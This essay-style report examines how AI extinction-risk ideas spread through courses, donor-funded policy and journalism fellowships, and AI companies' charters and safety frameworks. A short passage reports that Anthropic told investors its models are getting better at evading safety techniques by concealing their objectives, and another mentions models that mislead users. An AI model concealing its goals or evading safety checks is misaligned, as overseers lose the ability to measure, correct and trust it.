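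Grants bring in people who had no prior interest in the ideas. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had accepted money from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to take a term off teaching, without asking what beliefs lay behind it. When Ahmed first presented the study, Molly Crockett pointed out from the audience that research paid for by the tobacco industry carries disclosures, and asked whether this community had a similar custom. Ahmed replied that it tended to do the opposite: Ahmed and some colleagues had seen people on its forums suggest leaving out a project's connection to effective altruism.

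The study describes how beliefs could spread but does not measure how many people adopt them because of a course or a grant. People who already fear AI are more likely to sign up. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities, including AI ethics, in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economics and physics also have their own conferences, prizes and textbooks.

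The authors also take a side. In the same interview, Ahmed advised policymakers to work on problems with testable solutions instead of speculative ones. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. The people who reviewed this study of an inward-looking community therefore largely shared the study's outlook. This does not justify dismissing its observations, but the paper calls for the same caution as a safety paper that circulates on a safety forum.

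When someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, the few comments were about its long paragraphs and lack of a clear takeaway. More serious self-criticism has come from people who accept that AI could be catastrophic. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on keeping AI aligned with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and only one person assessed it. Navaie wants stricter checking because the possible harm is so large. Transformer likewise suggests that safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

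The Washington Post had drawn wider attention to the campus groups in July 2023 with Nitasha Tiku's article "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". The passages that Price quotes describe extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments on the fringes of tech culture. They also cite critics who say the claims sound more like religion than research, and who object to an obsession with one kind of catastrophe at the expense of others.

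Price replied that people who worry about such risks include leading scientists like Stuart Russell, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Price argued that a new technology has no accident record, so estimates of its dangers must rely on expert judgement. NASA had no large statistical trials before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, but its contractor's engineers had warned about the part that failed. This argument is a good answer to the description of the risks as "hypothetical", but it does not settle whether students hear enough from the other side or whether donors should pay for clubs devoted to one view of AI.

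Judging by the syllabuses, the critics' complaint about a focus on a single kind of catastrophe fits the 2021 course fairly well, since that course dealt mainly with AI that pursues the wrong goals, but it fits the 2026 courses less well because they also cover pandemics, cyberattacks and dictatorship.

A comment under the 2021 syllabus is a small piece of evidence against the comparison with religion. Before taking the course, a former participant had assumed that any superintelligence would single-mindedly pursue a goal, but learned from one of the readings that this was not logically necessary. The participant complained that the new required readings took such goals for granted. The course designer welcomed the criticism, agreed with it and changed the list. One exchange cannot represent thousands of students, but in this case the course had made someone less sure of a standard argument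 for catastrophe.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Few people have measured how such teaching affects its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did so for a single evening at Harvard University in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who ran the survey, so he was helping to test his own persuasiveness. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

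About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Of those 89, only 13 were students, and half worked outside academia. Each person chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the topic.

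| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the topic before. The figure for experts reflects just two people who lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The larger change in newcomers' estimates is more convincing, and newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Before the event, people who knew a lot and people who knew little had given similar estimates.

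The survey had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice but heard a talk on something else in between, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. People may have reconsidered because they were asked again, or they may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, a pressure that anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. Random changes of mind are a poor explanation for the newcomers' shift, since nine of the fifteen moved up and none moved down.

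The comparison between newcomers and experts is also weak because people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and an hour of unfamiliar arguments may have led some to conclude that they had known less than they thought. Another 64 people answered only one of the two surveys, and their views may have changed differently. No one surveyed the audience again a month later.

The event drew an unusual audience. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of catastrophe gave a median of 5%, although their question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. The audience's answers are therefore weak evidence of how a sceptical classroom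 would react.

Some course participants run experiments of this kind themselves. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran one as a BlueDot project. A hundred Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern about catastrophic risks, and about as many reported more support for regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion is easy to influence. But the experiment relied on participants' own judgments of how much their views had changed. It didn't measure their views beforehand or include a group that read about something else. The differences in effect between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

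### AI laboratories and ordinary companies

Companies hire people who have taken AI safety courses and also train their own staff. BlueDot Impact describes its *Technical AI Safety* course as "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and offer small grants to those who are ready to start a project. In 2025 BlueDot estimated that about 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs" at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute.

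That is about one graduate in five, but BlueDot does not say how many of these graduates work at AI companies or how it defines a high-impact job. Some would have found such work without the course, since many applicants are already engineers or policy specialists planning to change careers. The figure is good evidence that the courses and the laboratories draw on the same people, but weaker evidence that the courses got them jobs there.

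BlueDot's page for its *AGI Strategy* course addresses applicants as people who doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well. The same page lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among its alumni's employers. Someone can consistently doubt these companies' plans and work for them, because safety staff may be able to change what a company does. The course also gives the companies motivated recruits, trained at donors' expense, and teaches some of their future employees the vocabulary of existential risk.

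Most firms only use AI, and their training has a different purpose. Many of them are covered by Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act. As it took effect in February 2025, the article required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The right level depends on what employees already know, where they use the system and whom it affects. A bank that screens loan applications with AI, for example, would have good reason to teach its staff about errors and discrimination. Neither the article nor the definition mentions extinction or loss of control, so an employer could fulfil the duty without covering either.

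BlueDot does not try to serve this market. It tells applicants that *Frontier AI Governance* is "not a course on corporate compliance or internal AI-use policies".

Some material for managers does cover AI more advanced than today's. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offers a one-hour module on the teaching site Coursera about AGI and superintelligence. Its stated aims are to explain how machines of human or greater intelligence would alter global power and defence, and what leaders should plan for. They present superintelligence mainly as a matter of national security and do not mention extinction. This single example does not show how common such content is in corporate training.

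## Donor-paid fellows in Washington and in newsrooms

Two fellowships make it easier for people who finish an AI safety course to find an employer, by paying their salaries. The Horizon Fellowship places people in government offices and think tanks in Washington, and the Tarbell Fellowship places journalists in newsrooms. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in AI safety, has paid for much of both. The host directs the fellow's daily work, which supporters regard as a safeguard. Critics object that a donor with strong views on AI still pays some of the people who write the rules and the news.

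The two programmes have almost the same design. The details of Horizon's below come from its call for 2027 applicants, which Binghamton University reprinted in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Tarbell's come from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship* and Tech Jobs for Good's job advertisement, *The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism Jobs*.

| | Horizon Fellowship | Tarbell Fellowship |
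|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Federal agencies, congressional offices, think tanks | Newsrooms |
| Training | Three months, part-time and mostly remote | Three months, with a remote course and a week in person |
| Placement | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, sometimes renewed | 9 months |
| Salary | $78,000 to more than $190,000 | $75,000 to $135,000 |
| Who directs the work | The host office | The newsroom's editors |

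### How Horizon chooses and places fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had earlier helped launch a technology think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that while recruiting there, he met people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. He said that hiring them was risky and that it was often easier to hire policy staff and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the think tank's main funder. It also incubated Horizon's fellowship, provided almost $3 million for the first class in 2022, and gave grants to launch Horizon as a separate nonprofit.

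Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and take a short paid work test. They need to know about a technology but don't need policy experience. The fellows Horizon selects learn how the federal government works and how to write memos for officials. They then approach the offices they would like to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Hosts decide whom to take, but nearly all fellows find a place and most can choose among several offers. Horizon starts paying a fellow's salary when the placement begins.

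In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted to pay enough that money would not deter people, but not so much that Horizon would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The standard salary has since risen to $130,000.

### Politico's reports and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Schumer's three chief allies on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from a job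 at OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules.

The arrangement is legal because, as Lazzaro explains, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government. Politico complained that the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. In line with the distraction hypothesis, critics feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules to restrain technology companies.

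One of those critics was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI. He thought groups that shared Open Philanthropy's approach were telling lawmakers to be "scared out of your mind" and that only these groups could help. He expected any limit on who may work on risky AI to favour the companies already in the lead. Levine, answering for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would raise costs for rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for start-ups that build less dangerous systems. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, quotes both men.

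Levine and Venkatasubramanian were arguing about how licensing would affect competition, which depends on how a law is written. A licence required only for the largest models burdens their makers, while one that also covers smaller models could keep newcomers out. Neither argument is about what the fellows did in their offices.

Zwetsloot answered the Chronicle more directly, saying that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. Horizon also refuses money from any donor who seems to want a particular policy outcome. Asked about fellows from AI companies, he pointed out that some former employees are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

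The effective altruists on the forum disagreed about the story. Several thought that Politico had treated their movement unfairly and had ignored years of writing on how likely a catastrophe is. One replied that it was very reasonable to raise the foundation's investments, board seats and family connections in the AI industry. Another considered Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress a fact and thought that effective altruists should explain themselves better to outsiders.

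Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) supplied Congress with AI experts. In September 2023 it had six fellows in the Senate, two of them with Heinrich and Rounds, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). The six had worked in universities, federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google. Politico also examined the AAAS programme. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together provided about 35% of the programme's money.

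Anyone who objects to Horizon because its donors care about the outcome has at least as much reason to object to the AAAS programme, since the five companies backing it stand to gain or lose money from AI laws. Companies also have far more to spend. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. But comparing budgets understates what a fellow can do, because a fellow is part of the senator's staff that a lobbyist has to persuade.

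### What Horizon fellows worked on

Zwetsloot's examples from the first year have little to do with extinction. One fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID tests and masks. Others studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, and how to audit AI tools for equity.

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites Horizon's own profiles of fellows whose work was closer to the donors' concerns. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had supported export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to countries such as China. Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers those controls, had studied whether the controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology. Both received offers to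 stay in government. Many effective altruists favour such controls because they fear what China might do with advanced AI.

The Examiner's most striking case is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. While the fellow was there, his office also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A senator worried about China might well want both the bill and an adviser who understands chips, so the timing does not show who influenced whom.

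Fellows at think tanks can affect policy less directly. RAND, a research organisation that has hosted Horizon fellows, had considerable influence on the Biden administration's AI policy. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who once sat on Horizon's advisory board, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an upcoming White House action. The Examiner does not say that Horizon fellows wrote any of these analyses.

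Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has criticised Horizon because its fellows work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Examiner quotes him describing the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calling this a conflict of interest. The description is fair for Blumenthal's fellow, who had just left OpenAI, but poor for Horizon's main donors, who are philanthropists with an opinion about AI. Their opinion could still bias the fellows' work, and remedies for a financial conflict, such as selling shares, would not remove that bias.

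A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, although the Daily Caller News Foundation, another conservative outlet, had described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing" when it retold Politico's story. How most fellows spend their time remains unclear, because Zwetsloot chose his examples to show that the programme is useful and the Examiner chose its own to show that it is influential.

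### Horizon since 2023

Horizon kept growing despite the criticism. In its call for 2027 applicants, it describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, a new level for people with at least 12 years of experience, and a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship that places experienced professionals in executive-branch offices as soon as possible. In 2026 it also advertised a part-time course for people changing careers, including policy professionals newly interested in AI (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator*, 2026). A notice at Rutgers lists the White House and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, among Horizon's placements.

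Horizon's money has become harder to trace. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays money into an account and later recommends where it should go. The filings don't identify the donors behind these grants, and the National Philanthropic Trust gave the purpose of its grant only as "health". Donors of every political persuasion use such funds, often for ordinary tax reasons, but a senator who wants to know who pays a fellow would have to ask Horizon.

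Zwetsloot has said that fellowships are no long-term solution because the government needs its own permanent experts. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* similarly argued for expertise inside Congress, so that it relies less on industry briefings and fellows. Transformer is a newsletter on AI policy. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses that it is a project of the Tarbell Center and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the donor that launched Horizon.

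### Tarbell's donors, newsrooms and grants

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism started in 2022. Its fellowship grew from seven journalists in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Host newsrooms have included Bloomberg, the *Guardian*, NBC News, CBS News, *MIT Technology Review*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Time*. *Time* had taken four fellows by the end of 2025.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* uses public records to trace the center's funding. Coefficient Giving provided 89% of the traced money, and Jaan Tallinn another 8%. Most of the rest came from a fund run by effective altruists. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists donors from outside these circles, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but their share is small.

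Tarbell also funds journalism by non-fellows. In January 2026 it offered experienced reporters between $1,000 and $20,000 for work on subjects such as the accountability of AI companies, lobbying over AI policy, and military uses of AI, according to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026). In October it promised news organisations at least $10 million by the end of 2027, which they can spend on new reporting teams, among other things (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

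The first of the larger grants is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American broadcaster NPR with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. Another $250,000 will go to NPR, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Roose covered the 2023 extinction statement for the *New York Times*, three years before this grant. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the independent judges of Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, together with the editor of Transformer and an editor at the *Wall Street Journal*. Few reporters specialize in this field, so the same people are likely to keep meeting as judges, grantees and colleagues.

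### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow reporting that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. Tani (2025) revealed in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that one of the story's subjects had helped fund its author. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

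OpenAI declined to comment to Tani, and its complaint was about who had paid for the story, not its accuracy. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, thought it "telling" that the company had not addressed the findings. He said that a strict firewall separates Tarbell's donors from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company also said that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said that it has no part in coverage decisions. She was previously executive editor of *Time*, which regularly hosts Tarbell fellows.

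OpenAI was right about the disclosure, though, because readers of a story about a nonprofit would want to know that the nonprofit had helped pay the reporter's salary. The institute's gift was tiny compared with Coefficient Giving's, but Tallinn, who sits on the institute's board, has given Tarbell much more than the institute has. NBC could have avoided the argument by publishing the connection with the story.

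Tani concluded that editors may want to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He also thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic. His employer, Semafor, had an interest in the matter because it had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

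### The Washington Examiner's review

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows. It concluded that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and that many of their angles were popular with effective altruists who work on AI safety. The review gives no totals and does not explain how it sorted the articles. It also does not compare them with those of other AI reporters, so it does not show whether fellows write about safety more often than colleagues who cover the same companies.

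The review's examples are more informative than its conclusion. They include chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Almost all of these are present harms. Only the stories about models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends come close to the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction, so the articles would disappoint donors who hoped to fill newspapers with warnings about it.

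The Examiner argues that negative headlines about AI often suit effective altruists better than positive ones do. By that standard, almost any critical report about AI would count as evidence of influence, even one on electricity prices by a reporter with no connection to Tarbell. The Examiner did find some favourable articles. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient and, a few days later, that chatbots that flatter people might harm their mental health.

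A better-supported point in the review is that a newsroom cutting staff can keep covering AI if a donor pays the reporter, an advantage that subjects without donors lack. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on its Tarbell fellow.

### What an editorial firewall covers

Many nonprofit newsrooms follow rules written by the Institute for Nonprofit News. As Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* describes them, a newsroom keeps full authority over what it publishes, separates coverage decisions from all sources of revenue, and gives donors no right to review articles. In public health, The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates threats to health, accepts gifts and grants under a similar firewall, according to its *Policies*. Tarbell makes much the same promises, so its rules are not unusually lax.

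Visitors to The Examination's site can find out that it depends on donors and look up its policy. But a Tarbell fellow's article appears under the name of NBC or Bloomberg, whose readers will generally assume that the company pays its own reporters. A sentence disclosing the donor funding at the end of each article would correct that assumption, which a firewall at Tarbell does not do.

Such rules also don't cover the choice of subject. A donor who pays for health reporting gets more articles about health without speaking to an editor, and the same is true of AI. That may be welcome when a subject lacks reporters, but it means donors help decide which subjects the public reads about.

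AI companies support newsrooms too. Microsoft and OpenAI back a programme that gives ten news organisations, including the investigative nonprofit ProPublica, AI engineers for two years. The Lenfest Institute and another foundation pay for ProPublica's two engineers, who build tools and do not cover AI companies. They therefore pose less risk to coverage than a donor-paid reporter would, but a newsroom that depends on a company's support for its technology may still hesitate to offend that company.

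### Influence or selection

Suppose a fellow in a Senate office writes a memo about the risk of extinction from AI. The fellow may have learned to worry about it during the training, or may have worried for years and applied for that reason. Even if the donors didn't change the fellow's mind, they may have influenced the debate, because someone with that opinion now advises a senator.

Both programmes seek applicants among people who already take the risk seriously. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* advertised Horizon's fellowship on LessWrong, and a job board for effective altruists lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Tarbell posted *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* on the effective altruists' forum, telling readers that journalists can "lead the public debate on AI" and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". An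 editor might find those aims hard to reconcile with neutral reporting, though the post also mentions holding AI companies to account, which is ordinary journalism.

But Horizon also recruits through university careers offices and says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". The advertisements show that believers hear about the fellowships, but not how many of the fellows are believers.

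Hosts also choose whether to take a fellow. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were already leading the Senate's work on AI when they took Horizon fellows, and an office with no interest in the subject would have had little use for one.

A survey could help show whether the fellowship selects people who already worry most about extinction or persuades them to. An independent researcher could ask all applicants which AI risks worry them most, before anyone receives an offer, and ask again a year later. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of successful applicants put extinction first both times, compared with 20% of other policy staff. The fellowship would then have selected people who already held that view without persuading anyone else. If the share instead rose from 20% to 60% among successful applicants but stayed at 20% among those who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship would probably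 have changed minds.

To measure a fellow's effect on the host office, researchers could track the bills, letters and hearing questions of that office and of one whose offer the fellow declined. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so a typical placement leaves at least one such office for comparison. Researchers would still have to allow for fellows choosing the offices that were already most interested in their subject.

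Journalists' work is public, so researchers could remove the names from articles by Tarbell fellows and by other AI reporters at the same newsroom, then have readers sort them by subject and by the remedy they suggest. They could do the same with what the fellows wrote before Tarbell paid them. A fellow who wrote about extinction just as often before the fellowship did not get the idea from it, but may have reached many more readers because of it.

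Career figures don't show how many fellows would have entered these fields without a fellowship. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon now says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. But Horizon looks for people who want such careers, so many might have found a way in without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews charities for donors worried about AI, had a similar doubt about Tarbell. He was unsure whether people who want to report on AI need fellowships, though he would still have been happy to see Tarbell get more money.

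## How AI companies talk about extinction

Most people hear about extinction risk through the companies that build AI, which employ many graduates of the courses and readers of the same forums. OpenAI and Anthropic have written about the risk in charters, safety policies, essays and a securities filing, and their wording changes with the audience. Critics suspect that commercial interests also shape the wording, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and strict rules are easier for rich companies to follow than for poorer ones.

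### OpenAI's Charter and the GPT-2 release

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no product. The short text uses the term AGI twelve times but never uses "extinction" or "existential". OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and made an unusual promise to prevent one. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met these conditions.

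The Charter also argues for building the technology anyway. OpenAI thought that advocating safety would not be enough, and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text but, by OpenAI's own account, sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model and released a version about 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post about the model, gave the reasons as fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, all present harms. The post also justified the decision by citing OpenAI's Charter, a document about AGI, which had predicted that safety concerns would make the company publish less.

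OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and gave some partners early access. *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that in August OpenAI reported that it had seen no malicious use and knew of five groups that had replicated the whole model. It released the full version in November. In his 2026 statement of principles, Altman concedes that the fears were overblown in hindsight but credits the episode with leading OpenAI to release its later systems gradually, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

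Many researchers at the time called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI had nothing to sell to the public, but it did need staff and capital. The GPT-2 post ended its discussion of the risks with a line about hiring. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following month and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But the post also called the decision an experiment, admitted uncertainty about it and pointed out that others could reproduce the model, which weakens the case that OpenAI was advertising a unique product. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, later left to help found Anthropic.

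### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Anthropic made the Charter's argument its reason for existing. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company says AI might be "one of the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in ...". It describes building AI anyway as a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies among the leaders.

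*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the most pessimistic scenario, nobody can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's task would then be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that governments and others could prevent the development of dangerous systems, including Anthropic's own.

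OpenAI used its strongest language in the same months. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, Altman wrote that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential". He said a cap on shareholders' returns guarded against the temptation to release something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". Three months later, he and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

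The journalist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic that summer. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" and compared himself to a food writer at a new restaurant where the staff only wanted to discuss food poisoning. It would be hard for a company to coach so many employees to sound gloomy about its product, although it can choose which ones a reporter meets.

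### From extinction to thresholds

In 2023, the leading AI companies began to publish frameworks that set rules for when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These frameworks have little in common with conversations about extinction.

| Company | Framework | First version | Name for a threshold | Main dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | AI Safety Level | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research |
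| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | High or Critical capability | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Critical Capability Level | Biological and other weapons; cyberattacks; AI that does AI research; manipulation |

One fear is that AI could help someone start a deadly pandemic. Staff first work out what a model would have to do to make this much more likely, such as guiding a person with basic scientific training through producing a known pathogen. They then design a test, in which they might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the work, one with the model and one with only the internet, and have experts score the plans. If the group with the model does better by more than a set margin, the model has crossed the threshold. The company must then add protections before release,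 such as filters that block such questions and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give this kind of help.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction and far easier to test for. An engineer who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still run the tests and take the results seriously.

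Thresholds also influence what a company measures and reports. Staff build tests for the listed dangers, run them on each major model and publish the results, so unlisted dangers tend to get less attention. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version left it to other policies. All three companies study bias or job loss in other ways, but findings about either cannot trigger these safeguards. A framing that began with extinction therefore still determines which results can delay a release.

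The system also depends on the tests working. Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

Critics say Anthropic has loosened its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The 2023 version implied that the company would pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements, but allowed it to revise its commitments if competitors did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective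 Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic removed commitments to plan for pauses and to define each safety level before training models at the level below, without openly acknowledging the changes.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* emphasizes that every step came at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's valuation has risen for most of its life, so the same would have been true of almost any change to the policy, including a stricter one. The escape clause is better evidence, because Anthropic wrote it before it had much revenue to protect. It shows that the company was willing from the start to be bound only as far as its rivals were.

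### Amodei's essays of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay about powerful AI. In it he claims that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He asked for a fairly modest remedy, laws that would make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he considered this "the right place to start". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on.

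In June, Amodei asked for more government action in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing legislators to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic issued two policy proposals with the essay, one for binding audits of the most advanced models and one on job losses (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

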